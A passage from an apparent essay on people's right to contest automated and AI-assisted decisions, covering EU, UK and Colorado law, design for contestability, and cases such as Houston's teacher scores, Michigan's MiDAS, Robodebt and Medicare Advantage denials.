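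It would be a mistake to reverse a refusal whenever any model would have approved the applicant. A bank that trained enough models could find one to approve almost anyone near the threshold, which would in effect lower the threshold. The bank needs to decide in advance how many models it will train and what share of them must approve an applicant before it reverses a refusal. The recidivism paper also finds that the number of good models matters less than how much their predictions overlap, so multiplicity can be a far milder problem than worst-case calculations suggest.

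Some researchers would rather make the models agree. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) studies when models trained on separate samples will give nearly the same predictions. Agreement would make each decision look less arbitrary, but banks that used such models would tend to refuse the same people, which is the harm Creel and Hellman warn about.

All of this concerns what models produce. If a loan officer makes the decision, a different score might not have changed it, and *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that research on multiplicity generally does not test whether different scores change human decisions. An applicant refused by a human therefore has to show that the score affected the decision before he can complain that another model would have given him a better score.

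### Rejecting the rule itself

Freiesleben and colleagues hold decision-makers to their own principles. This approach is shrewd because most disputes never reach a court, and a bank that wants good borrowers has a strong reason to listen to an applicant who can show he is one. But an applicant may understand the bank's rule, agree that it was correctly applied to accurate data, and still think the rule is wrong.

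He might want the threshold at 0.55, because he thinks a bank is too cautious if it turns away people who are more likely than not to repay. Or he might object to the factors the bank considers. If it marks people down for living in an area with many defaults, and living there does predict default, then refusing him is epistemically correct, but he can still say that his neighbours' debts are not his. None of the three grounds helps him in either case. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge this and leave ethical objections to the large literature on fairness.

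The gap matters most where an institution's principles are bad. The officials behind Robodebt applied their averaging formula faithfully, so holding them only to that formula would have revealed no fault. The fruit picker with the false debt needed a standard from outside the scheme, and the law provided one, since the averaging was unlawful. Discrimination law also provides an outside standard, so an employer cannot answer a complaint of racial discrimination by showing that using race improved its predictions.

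If the rule is lawful, the applicant is objecting to the bank's policy, and challenging his own refusal is an awkward way to do that. His reasons for lowering the threshold to 0.55 aren't specific to him. If the bank accepts them, it owes a loan to everyone it refused with a score between 0.55 and 0.60, including those who never complained.

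## The right to contest: procedures and how they work in practice

An applicant with good grounds for objecting to a refusal also needs someone who is obliged to consider his objection. Otherwise, the bank could agree that his file wrongly records a missed payment, correct it for future applications and still let the refusal stand. On the third account of AI's proper role, the duty to reconsider matters more than whether a loan officer or a model made the first decision. In either case, the applicant must be able to make the bank reconsider and, if he is right, lend to him.

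### From due process to a right to contest

The idea grew out of American administrative law. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron points out that agencies traditionally published a draft and took comments before making a general rule, and gave a person notice and a chance to be heard before applying the rule to her. Software that decides benefits claims makes and applies rules without either safeguard. Programmers alter rules, often by accident, when they turn them into code, and the program then applies the altered rules to everyone. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between 2004 and 2007.

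A hearing may not help the claimant much. The notice may not give reasons she can respond to, and the official who hears the case may presume that the computer is right. An expert could show that it is wrong, but a court would probably not order the agency to provide one. The constitutional test for fair procedure, from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), weighs costs against benefits. Citron argues that it works badly for software because the cost of deciphering a system comes all at once, while the benefit builds up over many cases. Suppose it costs $60,000 to find a faulty rule that has deprived one claimant of $3,000. The inquiry would cost far more than she could recover, but if the rule has deprived 500 people of the same amount, finding it would recover $1.5 million.

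Citron wanted systems to record the facts and rules behind each decision, and hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's answer. She also thought that hearings were not enough, and that agencies had to test their software for faults themselves.

By 2021, most American proposals favored that second kind of remedy, such as audits and impact assessments of whole systems. Kaminski and Urban want to add an individual right, based on the traditional reasons for due process. People often know facts that the decision-maker lacks, so hearing them corrects mistakes. For example, an audit might show that a lender wrongly refuses 5 in every 100 applicants, but only the applicants can say which of them have a false entry on file. A hearing also treats people as having a say in their own affairs, and it forces whoever holds power to justify using it. Kaminski and Urban think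 these reasons can apply to private firms as well as governments.

### Four kinds of scheme

Kaminski and Urban sort contestation schemes along two axes. One is how much the law settles in advance. A rule gives precise instructions, while a standard leaves someone to work out later what it requires. The other axis runs from schemes that emphasise procedure to schemes that also give people substantive rights, so that the reviewer has a legal test to apply. Their four case studies fit the axes roughly as follows:

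| | Mainly procedure | Procedure and a substantive right |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | American copyright takedowns | American credit card disputes |
| Standard | The GDPR's right to contest | The EU's "right to be forgotten" |

The credit card scheme is the most useful to the person complaining. A cardholder has 60 days to dispute a charge in writing. The card company must acknowledge the dispute within 30 days and resolve it within 90. Meanwhile, the cardholder does not have to pay the disputed amount, and the company may not report the cardholder as late. The law also lists what counts as a billing error, so cardholders know what they have to show.

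The copyright scheme has equally exact steps but leaves courts to decide whether the material infringes copyright. If a platform removes someone's video after a complaint, she can send a counter-notice, and the platform must restore the video within 14 working days unless the complainant sues. Few people send one, because they must make their statement under penalty of perjury and risk a lawsuit.

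Under the right to be forgotten, a person can ask Google to stop showing certain links in searches for their name. Google then weighs the person's privacy against the public's interest in the information. The GDPR's right to contest an automated decision is even vaguer, because it specifies neither the procedure nor the grounds on which the person should win.

A standard can adapt to cases nobody foresaw, but a private firm that must fill in the details is designing the procedure for complaints against itself. Kaminski and Urban therefore want lawmakers to think about the design of the right to contest, especially where firms make many decisions quickly. They also insist on notice and transparency, without which meaningful challenges are impossible, and they would keep the audits.

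### The right to review in three statutes

Article 22(3) of the GDPR applies when a bank relies on contract or consent to automate a decision. The bank must give the applicant at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. It must normally respond within a month. The article does not require the human to be independent of whoever set up the system, or to give reasons for upholding a refusal.

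The safeguards in Article 22C of the UK GDPR include the same three rights, but they apply whatever the bank's legal basis, and ministers can add to them. Neither article gives any rights to an applicant whose file a loan officer has properly considered.

Colorado's act gives that applicant a right too, because it covers assisted decisions. He can ask for "meaningful human review", which the act defines. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, be trained for the job and consider the available relevant primary evidence. She must not default to the system's output. She must also have enough information to understand the system's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind the output.

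| | EU, Article 22(3) | UK, Article 22C | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer weighs the file | No right to contest | No right to contest | Right to review |
| Reviewer | A human at the organisation | A human at the organisation | A trained human with authority to override |
| Limit on the right | Contract and consent cases only | None based on cost | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Who can enforce it | Regulator, or the person in court | Regulator, or the person in court | Attorney general only |

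Colorado's definition is the best of the three, but the right itself is the weakest. An applicant whom the bank ignores cannot sue under the act. The attorney general must usually give the bank 60 days to fix the problem before taking action. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the act's first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

The act also lets applicants correct facts, but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can have a missed payment removed if it was recorded in error. If every fact on file is accurate and he still thinks a score of 0.58 is too low, he has to ask for a review of the decision.

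As Zweifel-Keegan explains, California instead requires businesses covered by its rules either to let people opt out of automation beforehand or to let them appeal afterwards to a human with authority to overturn the result. Employers and colleges do not have to offer either if they use a system only to assess applicants' ability and it works without unlawful discrimination.

### What is commercially reasonable

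Taken literally, "commercially reasonable" could make Colorado's right to a review meaningless. If a review costs a shop $40 and a new store-card customer brings it $30 in profit, the shop would lose money on every review. In August, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) published draft rules under which the customer's interests also count. The factors include the size of the harm, whether it is reversible, the value of looking at the evidence, and the firm's size and costs. The firm has to prove that a review would be unreasonable. If it has denied someone a basic need, such as housing, and the harm is severe and irreversible, a review is presumed reasonable.

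The draft also requires, whenever feasible, a reviewer who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Managers may not steer her, and the firm must protect her from retaliation. She has 45 days to complete the review, and the firm must suspend the outcome in the meantime "where possible". Her reasons must address the evidence in the case instead of repeating how the system works in general.

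One provision on corrections could matter more than any of these. If the firm got data from someone else and has no documents to support it, the person's word is enough to establish that the data is inaccurate. An applicant who disputes a missed payment that a data broker reported would then not have to prove that he paid.

The draft's examples are less demanding. In one, a shop's system refuses a customer a store card. A reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold and confirms the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence. This appears to conflict with the statute, which requires a reviewer to consider the relevant evidence available. It also comes close to the rubber-stamping that the definition seems meant to exclude, since a system can work as designed and still be wrong about a customer.

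The consumer group EPIC and two allies asked for stronger rules, while Crenshaw, for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for a delay of at least twelve months. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, reports that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November and kept the 45-day limit. The rules are not yet final, and a federal court has suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on a challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI first brought the challenge against Colorado's earlier AI law, and the National Law Review notes that the new act removed the duties at the centre of the case. People in Colorado will therefore probably gain the right in January before anyone can enforce it.

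### Designing for contestability

A right to contest works badly if engineers have built a system that nobody can question. Deirdre Mulligan, Daniel Kluttz and Nitin Kohli argued in *Shaping Our Tools* (2019) that designers should make systems contestable from the start. They studied lawyers who use software to find relevant documents in lawsuits. They thought an explanation at the end was not enough, and that professionals should be able to probe a system, disagree with it and reshape it as they work.

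Some work on contestability treats the expert who uses a system as the person who contests it. A lawyer might correct her document software, for example, or a loan officer might override a score. The loan applicant may benefit from the officer's skill without having any way to object himself. *From Stem to Stern* (2024) describes design research on contestability as focusing on developers and end users, while legal scholars have worked on rights for the people affected.

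*Contestable AI by Design* (2022), by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, brings the two together. It draws on earlier research to list five features that a contestable system should have: built-in safeguards, controls that let people intervene, explanations, a channel for requesting human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. It adds working practices, such as involving people who disagree with each other during development and monitoring the system after launch. For the bank, a review channel could be a button beside each missed payment, labeled "this is wrong", that sends the entry to someone who can remove it. The bank could also count how many entries from each data broker are disputed. If 300 people dispute entries from the same broker in a month, the bank should suspect the broker even before it finishes any reviews.

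Some evidence suggests that people value this. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues asked 267 people about an imagined loan decision. Participants thought the procedure was fairer when the applicant could contest the result, but human oversight had no detectable effect on their judgments. Judgments about an imaginary loan are a weak guide to how refused applicants feel, and an experiment of this size could miss a small effect, but the result favours the third account over the first.

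### Houston's teacher scores

Houston's school district used software from a private company, SAS, to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it ended some teachers' contracts partly because of low scores. The company kept its method secret, so neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate the scores.

The district also told teachers that it would not correct one score by itself, because each score depended on the others. A single correction meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone's results. Suppose three teachers have raw results of 60, 50 and 40, and the district compares each with the average, 50. If the first result should have been 75, correcting it raises the average to 55, and the second teacher drops below average although her own work has not changed. A right to contest a relative score has to allow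 for this, for instance by letting corrections raise a teacher's rating but not lower anyone else's.

In May 2017, federal judge Stephen Smith allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. He reasoned that they had a right to enough information to show that a score was mistaken, which they could not do without the data and the method. He did not order SAS to reveal its secrets, reasoning that a public body that cannot explain a secret algorithm well enough for a fair hearing can stop using it for such decisions. He rejected a separate claim that the scores were too irrational to use at all.

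The district settled that October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify, and it paid $237,000 towards the teachers' legal costs. The teachers, who had a union to pay for the case, won by challenging the procedure, and nobody established whose scores had been wrong.

People can't contest a decision without knowing its grounds, and general information about the data used is a poor substitute. In *Making review rights usable*, Kerry Thornhill, a master's student who commented on Colorado's rules, gives the example of a rejected job applicant. She has nothing to check if the employer says only that it considered "employment information", but if it says that it found four months of relevant experience and wanted twelve, she can check whether it missed some of her experience.

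### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. It compared claimants' reports with their employers' reports. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the system could spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March could then appear to have earned wages while claiming benefits.

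The system sent such people a questionnaire, often through online accounts they no longer checked, and gave them ten days to reply. If they did not answer in time, the system found them guilty of fraud. The state demanded the money back plus a penalty of four times the amount, so a supposed overpayment of $2,000 became a debt of $10,000 before interest. It could then take the money from wages and tax refunds.

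The agency later reviewed its cases from the first two years:

| How the agency found fraud | Cases | Share wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| By software alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |

Human involvement nearly halved the error rate but still left it scandalously high, though staff may also have handled different kinds of case.

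Claimants had the right to appeal within 30 days. Many learned of the accusation only after the deadline had passed, when the state seized a tax refund. Correcting the findings took appeals, lawsuits, journalists and a law school clinic. In 2022, Michigan's supreme court held that people could claim damages from the state for violating their right to due process, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

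MiDAS treated a person's failure to respond to an accusation as an admission of guilt. An agency that wants to do this should first have to show that the person received the accusation. A returned letter, or an account that nobody has logged in to since the last claim, is good evidence that they did not.

### Robodebt and the appeals that changed nothing

Australians who received Robodebt notices had to disprove debts calculated by an averaging formula. They needed payslips, sometimes from years earlier and from employers that no longer existed. Many paid because they could not find the documents or assumed the government was right.

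Some people did appeal, and some of them won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department cancelled or recalculated those debts but went on averaging for two more years. It did not challenge the rulings, though an appeal to a higher level might have produced a public decision that bound it in other cases. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so most other people with the same kind of debt, and their lawyers, never learned of them.

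The scheme ended after lawyers at Victoria Legal Aid took test cases to the Federal Court. In the first, the department reduced the applicant's debt to zero before the court could rule. In the second, brought by Deanna Amato, the department conceded in November 2019 that the debt was unlawful. When the court approved a later class settlement, it found that the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of that. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

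Carney's reviews strongly support the critics of individual appeals, because they were independent, competent and correct, yet left the system unchanged. But the appeals also identified the legal flaw more than two years before the department admitted it, and nobody was required to act on that finding. Without expanding the right of appeal, lawmakers could require an agency that loses on a point of law either to appeal or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. They could also require the tribunal to publish its decisions with the names removed.

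### Medicare Advantage denials

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans, funded largely by the US government, that cover more than half of older Americans on Medicare. Many treatments need the insurer's advance approval. According to the health research organisation KFF, the plans fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests for approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the refusals (about 374,000), and insurers at least partly reversed 81.7 percent of those they reviewed on appeal (about 306,000). About 2.8 million refusals were not appealed.

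These figures cover all refusals, whether or not software played a part. The best-known dispute about AI concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. Patients and their families sued the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. According to their complaint, after 19 days of therapy the insurer stopped paying for Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle, and his family spent about $150,000 on his care in the year before he died. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides staff and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge let the claim for breach of contract continue and excused the families from finishing Medicare's lengthy appeals first.

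The complaint says that patients who appeal win more than nine times in ten, but this does not establish its claim that the tool has an error rate of more than 90 percent. Only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, according to the complaint. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals, from which we can infer almost nothing about the other 99,800. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and an insurer may reverse a refusal because the doctor has sent a missing document.

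A random sample is a much better guide. Government inspectors examined refusals that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019, and found that 13 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's rules. At that rate, insurers would have wrongly refused about 416,000 requests in 2023. Some of the 306,000 reversals must have corrected these mistakes, but nobody can tell how many without knowing which appeals succeeded because of new documents.

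Patients who object to a refusal may still not appeal, so the low appeal rate doesn't show that they are content. In a 2023 KFF survey, about six in ten insured adults did not know, or were not sure, that they had a legal right to appeal. Patients in nursing homes are ill and may have only two days' warning before payment stops. The news site STAT also reported that some families won an appeal and then received a new refusal for the same patient days later.

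### Suspending the penalty and paying for help

A patient who may have to pay for her own care during an appeal will often go home instead, even if she would have won. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must give people a hearing before it stops their welfare payments, because they might otherwise have nothing to live on. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the full hearing afterwards.

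Suppose 100 people appeal against losing a benefit of $1,000 a month, the appeals take two months, and 40 of the people are right. Continuing everyone's payments costs the agency $120,000 for the 60 who lose, some of which it can recover. Stopping the payments leaves the other 40 without two months of money they are entitled to, and some may lose their homes. Suspending the decision during the appeal is well worth the cost here, though some people will file hopeless appeals just to get the extra payments. The case for suspension is even stronger for the fraud penalties in Michigan, because the state would only be waiting longer to collect a debt.

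A refusal of something new is harder to suspend. A bank cannot sensibly make a loan while it reviews its decision to refuse it, and an employer has to fill the job. The applicant can hope at most for a quick answer, and a review that takes all of Colorado's 45 days may come too late for someone buying a house.

People also need help that costs less than the decision is worth. Few people would pay a lawyer $2,000 to recover $900. The people in these cases who got results had help from a union, a university clinic or a legal aid office. Governments can fund such bodies, make an organisation that loses a review pay for the person's advice, or design a procedure that needs no lawyer. The credit card scheme comes closest to the last option, since the cardholder only has to write a letter and the company has to investigate.

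### Appeals as an excuse

Green's criticism of human oversight also applies to appeals. An organisation can defend a careless first decision by pointing out that anyone who disagrees may ask for a review.

It can also make money this way. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 treatments that cost $10,000 each. If patients appeal and win at the average Medicare Advantage rates, the insurer eventually pays for about 10 of them and saves roughly $900,000. More generally, if a treatment costs *C* and a share *q* of wrongful refusals ends in reversal, a penalty *P* for each reversal removes the profit only if

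*P* > *C*(1 − *q*) / *q*

If *q* is 0.096, the penalty would have to be about $95,000, more than nine times the cost of the treatment. Legislatures are unlikely to impose that on an insurer for an honest mistake. If three-quarters of the wrongly refused patients appealed and won, a penalty of about $3,300 would be enough.

Appeals therefore discipline an organisation only when many people use them. Where few do, somebody has to check first decisions directly, as the inspectors did by sampling refusals without waiting for patients to complain. Regulators could combine the two methods by treating a high reversal rate as a reason to inspect. A rate of 82 percent shows that the insurer often refuses before it has the information it needs, although it does not prove that most refusals are wrong.

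This is a reason not to treat the existence of an appeal as evidence that the first decisions are sound. It does not justify abolishing the appeals, which got about 306,000 requests approved in a year.

### Contesting as a group

Some objections apply to many people. An applicant who thinks the bank should not mark people down for their neighbours' defaults is objecting to a rule that affects everyone on his street, but a review of his own file only lets him ask for an exception.

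In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Margot Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri describe a shift in American and European law towards involving the groups that an AI system affects, for example by consulting them when an organisation assesses the system's risks. They argue that lawmakers should treat these groups as rights holders, and they propose several versions of a group right to contest AI systems.

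A group can do things that its members cannot do alone. It can compare refusal letters and notice that they all cite the same data source, and it can pay for the $60,000 inquiry that no single claimant could justify. It can also ask for a change to the rule itself. In Houston, that was the only remedy that would have worked, because nobody could correct one teacher's score without changing the others.

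Somebody has to speak for the group, though, and its members may disagree. If the bank stops counting neighbourhood defaults, applicants in poor areas gain, but the bank may raise interest rates for everyone, including poor applicants elsewhere. A residents' association that the bank funds may not press objections very hard. An organisation can also hold consultations and ignore what people say, so a group right, like an individual one, needs an obligation on the organisation to answer with reasons and someone outside it who can overrule the answer.

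Even with group rights, a Michigan claimant who stopped work in January would have had to say so, because her employer's quarterly report could not show it. If a group had persuaded the state to drop its averaging, somebody would still have had to work out what she was owed.

### Whether an AI may hear the appeal

European and British law require a human to be available when someone contests an automated decision. Colorado's draft goes further by barring automated decision-making technology from assisting the reviewer. Because the act excludes tools that only summarise or organise information, a reviewer could perhaps still use a language model to sort the documents, but not to score the case. Brazil's data protection law gives people a right to have an automated decision reviewed but does not require the reviewer to be human.

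Appeals lack time more often than anything else, and a second AI system could help because it can read a 700-page file in minutes. It would also be cheap enough to review every refusal, including those of people who never ask for a review. This would avoid the bias towards wealthy and confident people that Huq expects when people have to request a review.

The reviewing system may repeat the first system's mistake. If the bank reruns its model on the same file, it will get 0.58 again. A different model trained on the same past cases may have the same blind spots, and its agreement will then look like independent confirmation. The bank also chooses the reviewer and could pick one that rarely disagrees. Planted errors would reveal this, as they would with human reviewers, provided that a regulator, not the bank, plants them.

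One compromise is to let an AI reviewer grant appeals but leave every rejection to a human. Suppose 1,000 people appeal and 400 of them are right. The AI grants 320 appeals, 300 of them correctly, and passes the other 680 to humans. If each appeal takes a human half an hour, the humans need 340 hours instead of 500, and 300 people get the right answer the same day. The other 20 grants are mistakes. A benefits agency could tolerate them, but where people compete for one job or one flat, each mistaken grant takes something from somebody else.

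Pressure to automate reviews will probably grow because appellants can use AI too. Free AI tools already draft appeal letters to American health insurers. If these tools raised the share of Medicare Advantage refusals that people appeal from 11.7 to 30 percent, insurers would face about 960,000 appeals a year instead of 374,000. Insurers could respond by hiring many more reviewers, automating more of the reviews, or refusing fewer requests.
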